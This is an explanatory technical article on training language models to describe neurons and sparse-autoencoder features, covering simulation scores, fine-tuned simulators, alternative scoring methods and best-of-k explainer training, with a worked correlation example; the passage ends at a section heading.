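# Training language models to describe neurons and features using simulation scores

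## What neuron and feature descriptions are, and why models are trained to write them

A neuron description is a short text in ordinary language that states what kind of input activates one unit inside a language model. Examples from Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, include "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s." Language models contain too many units for people to inspect one at a time, so researchers have other language models write the descriptions. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In 2023, OpenAI said the work could help with safety because examining a model's internals might reveal whether it relies on a biased shortcut or engages in deception, which its outputs alone may not show.

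At first researchers prompted general-purpose models to write descriptions. More recently they have trained models to write them, which requires a measure of how good a description is, usually the simulation score. A second model reads the description and a text, and predicts how active the neuron or feature will be at each point in the text. The score measures how closely those predictions track the actual activations.

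### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), by Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce, the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st" becomes eight tokens: "Sub", "missions", "are", "due", "September", a space, "1" and "st". The model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, which its layers update in sequence.

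A neuron is one unit in such a layer. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. This produces a single number for each token, called the neuron's activation. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Its neurons can also have large negative activations, so Choi and colleagues write separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations.

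For example, one of these neurons, number 8,883 in layer 31, is most active on texts with no common subject, including a securities notice in capital letters, an entry from a bug tracker and an Italian sentence about black holes. The neuron responds to spelling, across languages and topics, and the best description that Choi and colleagues obtained is a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

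### Sparse autoencoders and their features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated things, so no single description fits them. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic report a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by assigning each pattern its own combination of neurons. Any one neuron then takes part in many patterns.

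A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the internal states of the model under study, the subject model. Its encoder turns an internal state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature, and the number there is the feature's activation at that token. Its decoder then rebuilds the original state from the few active features:

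$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the internal state, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, called the feature's decoder direction, is what the feature adds to the state when it is active. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt state and the total activation of the features. The second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time.

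Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic later trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They found fewer than 300 features active on an average token. One feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Whenever it is active, its decoder direction is added to the sum above. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to write as if it were the bridge.

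Most features do not closely match any single neuron, so they need their own descriptions. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. About 65% of the 34 million features stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly twelve million to describe.

### The explain-simulate-score loop

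Most later work builds on the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2023. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons, and used the much larger GPT-4 to explain each neuron in three steps.

1. **Explain.** GPT-4, as the explainer, received excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. It wrote a short description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), there were five excerpts of 64 tokens each, and for neurons active on fewer than a fifth of tokens the prompt singled out the nonzero ones.
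2. **Simulate.** GPT-4, now as the simulator, received the description and some new excerpts, without the real activations. It predicted the activation at each token on the same scale.
3. **Score.** The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

If the description is "days of the week", the simulator should predict a high value on "Wednesday" and zeros on the words around it. But if the neuron is active on every capitalised word, the predictions miss most of its activity and the correlation drops.

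In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add that the OpenAI team had a more direct test called ablation scoring, which puts the simulated activations back into GPT-2 and checks whether its output changes. This took a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation as a proxy. The team also worried that a description might predict activations through a code that people couldn't follow, and checked that people did prefer the higher-scoring descriptions.

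OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored badly. Over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the released descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and counted about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total. Choi and colleagues cite an average score of 0.151. Scores fell in deeper layers and fell steeply for larger subject models, a drawback for a method ultimately intended for the largest models. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those people wrote, and OpenAI judged that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting.

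The team raised scores by asking GPT-4 to think up possible counterexamples to its own description, measuring how active the neuron was on them, and having GPT-4 revise the description accordingly. Scores also rose slowly as the explainer model became more capable.

Another experiment suggested that the neurons themselves were part of the problem. The OpenAI team started from a random direction in the internal state of layer 10, described it, adjusted it to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.718 for the resulting directions, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This comparison favors the directions, because the procedure tuned them to raise the same score used to evaluate them. SAE features allow a fairer test because their training doesn't use descriptions. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to explain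 and simulate 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and found the features significantly more predictable on average. The low scores in 2023 were therefore partly due to using neurons as units, though the explainer's limitations also contributed substantially.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still includes this loop among its scoring methods for SAE features, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator and the same scale from 0 to 10.

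### From prompting an explainer to training one

In the 2023 work, GPT-4 was an ordinary general-purpose model following instructions. To get better descriptions from such a model, researchers can change the prompt or add steps to the process. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) compared several prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5, partly by how close the resulting descriptions came to OpenAI's published ones. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to revise a description based on the neuron's activations, and it reports higher correlation scores than methods that write the description in a single pass. However, extra rounds of revision add work for every neuron, which is a problem because there are so many neurons to describe.

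Producing and scoring descriptions was already expensive without revision. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a very small model by then. Scoring was the most expensive part. Simulating activations on five excerpts took about 24,000 prompt tokens, while writing a description took fewer than 1,000. EleutherAI brought the estimate down to $1,300 with an open model, largely by replacing simulation with simpler tests in which the scorer only has to identify which excerpts fit the description. Even a cheap pipeline has to be rerun for each new SAE, though. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object to this repetition, because someone must again run the subject model over a large body of text, collect the excerpts that activate each feature most strongly, and have a model summarise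 them. They also think that the resulting descriptions are superficial, because the explainer works only from what the excerpts have in common and has no access to the feature's representation inside the model.

Developers can put the work of getting good descriptions into training a model once, then reuse that model, called the explainer, to describe many features. In supervised fine-tuning, they take a model that has already been through general training and train it further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, so that the desired outputs become more probable. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If a direction in the subject model is active on the tokens "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the desired output is "city names", and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the explainer assigns to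 those words. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the paper's explainers could describe features that were not in the training data.

Someone has to supply the desired descriptions, and people are too slow to write one for every neuron. Choi and colleagues had an expert try, and each neuron took about 3.6 minutes. At that pace, describing each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once would take about 27,500 hours.

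The 2023 loop scored every description, and those scores could have been used to train the explainer. The OpenAI team instead used them to compare methods and report results, though it said at the time that machine-learning techniques could probably improve the descriptions. In 2024, Choi and colleagues used the scores for training. They sampled many descriptions of each neuron, kept the one with the highest score, and fine-tuned an explainer on the selected descriptions. Their pipeline covered all 458,752 neurons for about $21,000, or $0.046 each.

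An explainer that learns from a score also inherits the score's gaps, which is the central difficulty of this approach. The score can expose a description that sounds plausible but predicts activations badly. For the Llama neuron that follows the letters "ab", one of the explainer's other attempts was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". A person looking at the securities notice and the bug tracker might well accept that description, but it scored 0.01, against 0.86 for the list of fragments. However, a description that predicts activations well can still misstate what the neuron does in the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The description "full stops" would predict its activations almost perfectly, but would leave open whether the neuron makes a capital letter more likely next or adds one to a running count of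 sentences.

This gap also appears in real models. EleutherAI examined a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that is active on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern. The feature makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. A simulator given a description of this effect would have to work out from the text alone where Pythia was about to favour a gendered pronoun, so the correct description could easily score worse than a vague one about punctuation. Huang and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and found no evidence that the model was using those neurons to handle the concepts in the descriptions.

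## Computing a simulation score and training the simulator

A simulation score is simple to calculate. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the texts and getting a simulator that is accurate and uses little enough compute to run millions of times.

### From activations to a correlation

Researchers first run the subject model over the texts and record the neuron's activation at every token. Raw activations have no natural unit, and one neuron may peak at 3 while another peaks at 30. Researchers therefore convert each neuron's values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They set the highest activation to 10 and anything at or below zero to 0, and scale the rest in proportion. For a neuron that peaks at 3.0, an activation of 2.4 becomes 8.

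The simulator works on the same scale. At each token it gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The prediction is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{v=0}^{10} v\,p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the simulator gives to the value $v$ at token $t$. If it gives 0.6 to the value 9, 0.3 to 10 and 0.1 to 6, the prediction is the weighted average, 9.0. The average keeps information that the most probable value alone would lose, such as whether the simulator put nearly all its probability on one value or split it between 0 and 9.

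All the tokens from all the texts then go into one pool, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the real values $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ across the pool:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the pool. The numerator grows when the real and predicted values rise above and fall below their averages at the same tokens. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the simulator predicts the same number everywhere, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

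### A worked example

The example below reuses the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st", with a hypothetical neuron that is active on the parts that state a deadline. The activations and predictions are invented.

| Token | Real value | Predicted from "deadlines" | Predicted from "month names" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| missions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| due | 8 | 9 | 0 |
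| September | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| (space) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| st | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The real values average 2.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 70. For the "deadlines" description, the predictions average 2.875, their squared distances add up to 66.875, and the numerator is 66.5. The score is 66.5 / √(70 × 66.875), or 0.97. For "month names", the numerator is 35 and the predictions' squared distances add up to 87.5, so the score is 35 / √(70 × 87.5), or 0.45. This score is lower because the description predicts the activation on "September" but misses the others.

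Large activations affect the score most. If the "deadlines" simulator had wrongly predicted 0 only on the final "st", the score would have fallen to 0.94. The same error on "due" instead, where the neuron is most active, would have lowered it to 0.39. A neuron is typically inactive on most tokens, so a few large activations can determine how well its description scores.

Correlation also doesn't depend on the scale or offset of the predictions. The month description would still score 0.45 if the simulator had predicted 1 on "September" instead of 10. A simulator that predicted 5 on every inactive token, and 7, 6.5, 6 and 5.5 on the four active ones, would score 1.00 despite being wrong by 5 points on half the sentence. This is mostly harmless, because a phrase like "deadlines" doesn't specify how large the activations should be. But a high score is not evidence that the predicted values are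 right in absolute terms, and anyone who wants to put them back into the subject model has to rescale them first.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) provides some independent support for using correlation. It put 18 measures of agreement between a neuron and a description through two sanity checks, one with missing concept labels and one with extra ones. A usable measure should give a worse score in both cases. Only five passed, including Pearson correlation. However, these checks test only the formula, which can give very different scores depending on which texts are used.

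### Which texts to score on

The scoring texts must be new to the explainer, because otherwise a description could score well just by listing what was in the exemplars. Choi and colleagues combined a million chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text, since their subject model was trained on web text and then tuned for chat. They divided the collection into three equal parts, one for the explainer's exemplars, one for scoring and choosing between descriptions, and one for final tests. On a sample of 100 neurons, scores on the third part were only 0.04 lower on average.

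Choi and colleagues scored each neuron's descriptions on 25 excerpts of up to 95 tokens. Twenty were the excerpts on which the neuron was most active, and five were random. This mixture, known as top-and-random, comes from OpenAI's 2023 work.

Most neurons are active too rarely to be scored on random text alone, even though that would seem more honest. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. If a feature is active in one excerpt out of a thousand, a random set of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of containing an active excerpt. In the other 97.5% of cases, the real values are all zero and the correlation is undefined. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason not to rely on random text alone. Although many neurons are polysemantic, it is still useful to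 know whether the method would work if researchers had units with a single meaning. The excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly are closer to that case.

The five random excerpts are included to penalise broad descriptions. Suppose the worked example also included the sentence "We moved house in September of last year", counted as eight tokens, and the neuron was inactive on all of them. The "deadlines" simulator predicts zeros, and its pooled score rises slightly to 0.98. The "month names" simulator predicts another 10 on "September", this time wrongly, and its score falls from 0.45 to 0.27.

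But the penalty only arises if the random text happens to contain something the description wrongly includes. If the extra sentence had mentioned no month, the "month names" description would have predicted eight correct zeros, and its score would have *risen* to 0.50. Five random excerpts will seldom contain a month name used outside a deadline, let alone something rarer, which is one reason the score is lenient towards broad descriptions.

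The other 20 excerpts are also biased, because they all come from the top of the neuron's activation range. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue that testing only on highly activating inputs measures recall, the share of the neuron's activity that the description covers. It doesn't measure precision, the share of inputs matching the description on which the neuron is active. Even recall is measured only for strong activations, which can differ in kind from weak ones.

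Paulo and colleagues describe an SAE feature whose most strongly activating excerpts are about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explainer that saw only those excerpts gave that as the feature's description. Another description, written from excerpts across the whole range of activation, added zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy. When a model used each description to pick out activating texts from the whole range, it was right 93% of the time with the wider description and 74% with the narrow one. If the researchers had tested only on the top excerpts, the narrow description would have looked at least as good.

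Wider sampling does not always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explainer given excerpts from the whole range wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles. That description scored 54%, little better than guessing, while the one written from top excerpts scored 89%.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't cover all of a neuron's behaviour. They also found that the neurons with the most influence on a given output are sometimes only moderately active for that output, below the range their descriptions cover. An explainer trained on these scores therefore learns to describe what a neuron does when it is most active.

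### Why prompted simulators are slow

The simplest simulator is a general-purpose model with a prompt that explains the task, shows a few solved examples from other neurons, and then gives the description and the text. Several methods can extract the predicted activations from the model, and they require very different amounts of compute.

One method is to ask about a single token at a time. Each request contains the instructions, the examples, the description and the text up to that token, and the model answers with one number. This is easy to set up, but a 95-token excerpt takes 95 nearly identical requests.

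OpenAI's faster "all at once" method uses the probabilities that a language model computes for the next token at every position in a prompt. The prompt lists the excerpt's tokens in a column, each followed by a tab and a placeholder where the activation would go. At each placeholder, the researchers look up the probabilities the model assigned to "0", "1" and so on up to "10". This gives a prediction for every token in a single pass, without the model generating any text.

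But this method needs the model's probabilities for tokens in its own prompt, and Paulo and colleagues note that the providers of the best closed models don't offer them. With those models, researchers can get predictions one token at a time, or have the model copy out the text with a number beside each token. Copying gives one whole number per token instead of a weighted average, and it fails if the model doesn't reproduce the text exactly.

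Choi and colleagues found even the all-at-once method too slow, because only a large model can do the task from a prompt alone, and the tabs and placeholders make the prompt much longer than the text itself. They also planned to score almost 23 million descriptions, since each of the 458,752 neurons had 25 candidates for its positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. Scoring each description on 25 excerpts meant simulating about 573 million excerpts.

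The choice of model also affects the scores. Atkinson and Feucht say that larger models make better simulators, though in the OpenAI work even the best simulators did worse than people. Paulo and colleagues got higher simulation scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A low score may therefore mean that the description is poor, that the neuron has no short description, or that the simulator misapplied a good description.

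### Fine-tuning a small simulator

Choi and colleagues solved this by training a small model only to simulate. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also their subject model, to produce activations directly. The input is just the description followed by the text, with no instructions, solved examples, tabs or placeholders. At each token of the text, the simulator predicts an activation from 0 to 10 instead of the next token. The training loss includes only the predictions at the text's tokens, not the description's.

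The training data had to consist of descriptions, texts and real activations. The texts and activations were easy to get by running the subject model, but accurate descriptions were harder to get. A simulator should learn from accurate descriptions because its job is to predict what they imply, and writing enough of them by hand would have been expensive. An explainer could supply plenty of descriptions, but their quality varied, and identifying the good ones required a simulator. A simulator trained on many descriptions that don't match the accompanying activations may learn to give the description too little weight and to guess from the text.

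The researchers got around this by training two simulators, one after the other.

1. **A rough simulator, from random descriptions.** They sampled 2,000 neurons across all layers and added 109 more, for a reason explained below. With two signs per neuron and 25 excerpts per sign, this gave 105,450 training sequences. They paired each excerpt with a description chosen at random from the explainer's candidates for that neuron, good or bad. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 64 sequences, or slightly less than one pass through the data.
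2. **A final simulator, from the best descriptions.** They sampled 2,000 new neurons, used the rough simulator to score all the candidate descriptions, and kept the best one for each neuron and sign. They paired it with five of the 25 excerpts, which makes about 20,000 sequences. Training ran for 650 steps of 32 sequences, or about one pass.

The rough simulator only has to be good enough to rank the candidates. Even a noisy ranking gives the final simulator better descriptions than a random choice would. The procedure has no outside check on accuracy. If the rough simulator is biased towards a certain style of description, that style becomes more common in the final simulator's training data. Relatedly, Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can teach a simulator links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't recognise.

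The 109 additional neurons were included because of a problem with special tokens, the control markers that show a chat model where a text begins, who is speaking and where a turn ends. Some neurons are active on exactly these markers, so a correct description has to mention them. But the simulator splits text into tokens with the same tokenizer as the subject model. When a marker appeared in a description, the tokenizer turned it into the real control token, and the simulator couldn't score the description. The researchers added four new tokens to the vocabulary, one for each affected marker, and replaced every marker in the input with its stand-in. Each of the 109 neurons had at least one description that mentioned a special token, so the simulator could learn from them what the stand-ins meant.

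Choi and colleagues' simulator shares a tokenizer with the subject model, so its predictions are for the same tokens as the real activations. A prompted simulator from another model family may split words differently, which makes its predictions hard to compare with the real activations. However, Choi and colleagues' simulator can only score descriptions for subject models that split text the same way it does.

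The fine-tuned 8B simulator needed only 2,891 GPU-hours to score about 23 million descriptions, or about half a GPU-second per description. This cost $5,174, a quarter of the whole project's cost. The simulator also gave higher scores than a prompted Llama-3.1-70B. For the automated system's descriptions of 100 neurons, the average score was 0.61 with the fine-tuned simulator and 0.38 with the prompted model. For a human expert's descriptions of the same neurons, the averages were 0.55 and 0.34.

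Some of that increase is presumably real skill, since the small model had trained on the task and the large one hadn't. Some may reflect familiarity, because the small model had trained on descriptions by a similar explainer. The researchers also didn't try to find a better prompt for the large model. The descriptions were identical in the two conditions, so the gap of 0.23 comes entirely from the simulator. Scores from different simulators therefore can't be compared with each other. The ordering is more trustworthy, since the automated descriptions scored higher on average than the human ones with both simulators.

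Transluce has published the weights as *llama_8b_simulator* under the MIT licence. It has since released a second fine-tuned simulator, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, for descriptions of features.

### Detection, fuzzing and generation

Several scoring methods need less compute than simulation, and three of them could also supply the training signal for an explainer. EleutherAI explains them using the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description of this feature can be too broad or too narrow. "The word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers everything that activates the feature but also much that doesn't, such as a bus stop. "'Stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop".

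In **detection**, a scorer model is given the description and a shuffled set of texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature, without having to predict where in the text it activates. EleutherAI used 70 texts per feature, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range and 20 random ones on which the feature was inactive. These were given to the scorer five at a time. The score is the proportion of texts the scorer classifies correctly, with the active and inactive groups weighted equally. Some later versions instead use the AUC, which is the chance that the scorer ranks a random active text above a random inactive one. Random guessing gives 0.5 on either measure.

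In **fuzzing**, the scorer receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the active ones. EleutherAI took seven activating texts from each tenth of the range, marking active tokens in five and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. Given the description "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", the scorer should accept a mark on "stop" in "I won't stop now" and reject one on "now".

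**Generation** reverses the procedure. A model reads the description and writes new texts that should activate the feature, ten per description in EleutherAI's version. The researchers run the subject model on these texts, and the score is the number that activate the feature. Summarize and Score, a related method that Atkinson and Feucht describe, instead subtracts the feature's average activation on unrelated texts from its average on the new ones and expresses the difference in standard deviations.

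These scores only partly agree. Paulo and colleagues computed several of them for the same 800 descriptions of SAE features, and the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. For example, the description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing task was easy because the marks were either inside a web address or nowhere near one. The simulator had to predict which parts of the address would be active, which the description didn't specify.

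Another description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. It identified the right kind of word, mostly "is", but included too little about the surrounding context. Fuzzing marks the word, so the scorer could match it to the description, but in detection the scorer had to rely on the context.

### What each score offers as a training signal

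Paulo and colleagues propose using such scores as feedback when training explainers. A score used this way has to separate better from worse descriptions of the *same* neuron, and do so millions of times. Cost is the most obvious consideration, and the table gives their estimates for a prompted Llama 70B that scores each feature on 100 texts.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
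|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, token-by-token simulation would cost $219,100. These prices are a strong reason to avoid prompted simulation, but they don't apply to a fine-tuned simulator. Choi and colleagues' $5,174 is about $23 per 100,000 descriptions with 25 excerpts each, or roughly $90 if they had used 100 excerpts. That is less than a sixth of the price of prompted detection, even though their excerpts were longer. The comparison is rough because one figure is for rented GPUs and the other is for a commercial service, and it leaves out the cost of training the simulator. Someone could presumably fine-tune a small detector too. Still, with enough descriptions to score, using a small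 specialised model can save more money than switching to an easier task.

Simulation scores are more fine-grained than detection scores, which is a reason to prefer them, at least for neurons. A simulation score depends on which tokens are active and how strongly, so training on it rewards an explainer for naming the exact tokens. Detection can give a perfect score to a description that picks out the right texts but names the wrong word. Simulation scores also vary continuously, which helps to rank 25 similar candidates. With EleutherAI's 70 texts, changing one answer moves the detection score by either 1 or 2.5 percentage points, so candidates of similar quality will often tie. Scorers that report probabilities can reduce the number of ties.

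The additional detail may be less useful for SAE features. Paulo and colleagues point out that a feature is inactive nearly everywhere, so simply predicting "on" or "off" already captures most of the variation. They would rather spend the money on more texts from a wider range of activation. Current descriptions also seem to lack the finer detail. In EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations*, descriptions identified fewer than half of the active features in arbitrary text and were little help in predicting how active those features were.

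Human judgement doesn't clearly favour one score. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of how well 81 descriptions matched particular texts, and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, EleutherAI had found that scorers mostly agreed on correctly marked texts but "utterly" failed to spot the wrongly marked ones, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* rates fuzzing as the least reliable score and detection as the most stable.

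Simulation, detection and fuzzing all measure precision poorly. Detection always includes texts on which the feature is inactive and gives them as much weight as the active ones, but when those texts are random, almost any description can exclude them. The scorer can reject a recipe or a football report whether the description says "'stop' after 'don't'" or just "'stop'". Measuring precision well requires hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. EleutherAI tried to find some by taking texts that activate features with similar decoder directions.

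Generation is better at detecting descriptions that are too broad. Given the description "the word 'stop'", a model will probably write about bus stops and full stops. The feature will stay inactive on those sentences, so the score will fall without anyone having to collect counterexamples. Generation misses descriptions that are too narrow, such as "don't stop", because ten sentences containing that phrase would all activate the feature and give the description a perfect score.

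Generation is also awkward to use at scale because every new description requires new texts and another run of the subject model, while the other scores can reuse activations recorded once. A low score can also result from poorly written texts, even if the description is good. When EleutherAI tried the method on 300 descriptions, many failed to produce activating texts, and the researchers could not tell whether the descriptions left out essential context or the model writing the texts had produced poor examples.

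## Training an explainer on its best-scoring descriptions

In 2024, Choi and colleagues trained an explainer to imitate the best-scoring of many sampled descriptions. They released the explainer along with a database of descriptions for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and researchers were still using both in 2026.

### The procedure

Anyone repeating the work would need the subject model, a large collection of texts, a general-purpose model to write the first descriptions, and a fine-tuned simulator to score them.

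1. Run the subject model over the first third of the texts, in excerpts of up to 95 tokens. For each neuron, keep the excerpts with the highest activations as exemplars of its positive side and those with the lowest as exemplars of its negative side. Treat the two sides as separate units from here on.
2. Put double curly brackets around the most active tokens in the exemplars. Set the threshold so that at least three tokens in each prompt have brackets.
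3. Write a prompt that contains instructions, one solved example and 10 to 20 of the exemplars.
4. Sample *k* descriptions. Vary the exemplars and the solved example from one sample to the next, so that the descriptions differ.
5. Score every description on the second third of the texts and keep the best one.
6. Repeat this for a few thousand neurons, then fine-tune the explainer on the results. The input is a set of bracketed exemplars, now without a solved example, and the desired output is the winning description.

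Llama's neurons need two sets of exemplars because each neuron multiplies two numbers together:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{z}) \times (\mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{z})$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the internal state that the layer receives, and $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ are the neuron's two lists of weights. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero, so the first factor mostly controls whether the neuron is active, and the second controls the sign of its activation. Positive and negative activations can correspond to different subjects. One neuron has its highest activations on texts that mention the east coast or the eastern Sierra, and its lowest on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other parts of the Pacific Northwest. A single description covering both, such as "regions of the United States",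 would leave out this contrast.

The brackets in step 2 replace OpenAI's format, which listed every token next to its activation and took about four times as many tokens as the plain text. A year earlier, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* had tested a similar change, using square brackets, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 886. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.19, while with GPT-4 the format made no significant difference. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model of the time, and also got higher scores with brackets than with the list. Their simulator had been trained on descriptions written from bracketed text, which could have favored the brackets, so they repeated the comparison on 100 neurons with an untuned simulator. The brackets still scored higher.

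The solved example in step 3 comes from a set of 19 "neuron puzzles", activation patterns that the OpenAI team made up along with the right answers. On 1,000 neurons, using more than one example lowered the average score at every value of *k*. On 2,000 neurons, asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step before answering also lowered the average score.

Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the samples more alike. If so, choosing the best of 25 would improve little on taking the first. But this can't be the whole explanation, because additional examples lowered the score even when the researchers took only one sample. The researchers also wrote two solved examples for the step-by-step prompt, so the second example may account for part of the drop with that prompt.

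### Selection on one neuron

Neuron 8,883 in layer 31, which responds to the letters "ab", shows how much selection can matter. Choi and colleagues published five of the descriptions the explainer wrote for the neuron's positive side.

| Description (some shortened) | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |
| tokens with specific capitalized letters, especially "A", "B" | 0.28 |
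| mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something | 0.08 |
| specific delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| specific terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

Among the low-scoring descriptions, the one about stability covers the meaning of a few words such as "stable" but omits the letters they share with the rest. The one about "delimited terms" seems to describe the brackets in the prompt. The simulator receives plain text without brackets, so it can't use this description to predict activations. The best-scoring description even includes the Cyrillic letters "НАБ", equivalent to "NAB", from a Russian exemplar about data sets.

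The five scores average 0.25, so a single sample would probably have produced a poor description, even though a good one exists. If the explainer describes a neuron well in one attempt out of five, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts is good is $1 - 0.8^{25}$, or 99.6%. If it succeeds only once in fifty attempts, that chance drops to about 40%. Sampling therefore helps most with neurons that the explainer can already describe some of the time, and training can make those good attempts more frequent.

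### Why imitating the winners raises the score

The loss in step 6 is the usual fine-tuning loss. It depends only on the probability the explainer assigns to the winning description, so it would be the same if a person had written that description. The score affects training earlier, by determining which description the explainer is trained to produce.

The size of that effect follows from a short calculation. Let $p_0(h)$ be the probability that the original explainer writes description $h$, and let $F(h)$ be the share of its descriptions that score lower than $h$. For $h$ to win, it has to be one of the *k* samples and the other $k-1$ samples all have to score lower. Leaving ties aside, the probability that $h$ becomes the training target is approximately

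$$p_k(h) \approx k\,F(h)^{k-1}\,p_0(h).$$

With 50 samples, a description that scores higher than 99% of the others is about 31 times as common among the targets as in the explainer's ordinary output. One that scores higher than 90% is only 0.29 times as common, and a mid-ranked one almost never appears. The loss is lowest when the explainer's output follows $p_k$, so fine-tuning moves the explainer towards high-scoring descriptions even though the fine-tuning itself doesn't compute any scores.

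This has drawbacks compared with methods that use the score itself as a reward. The explainer is trained only on the best description for each neuron, so it gets no direct evidence of what was wrong with the other 49. How far the best description outscored the others has no effect either. Choi and colleagues mention no minimum score, and if there was none, a neuron whose best description scored 0.1 would count as much in training as one whose best scored 0.86. The explainer would then be trained partly on descriptions that hardly predict a neuron's activations.

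The advantages are mostly practical. The researchers can calculate all the scores in advance, and they don't need access to the explainer's weights. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, a proprietary model, on pairs of inputs and outputs, which is all this procedure requires.

### From GPT-4o-mini to Llama

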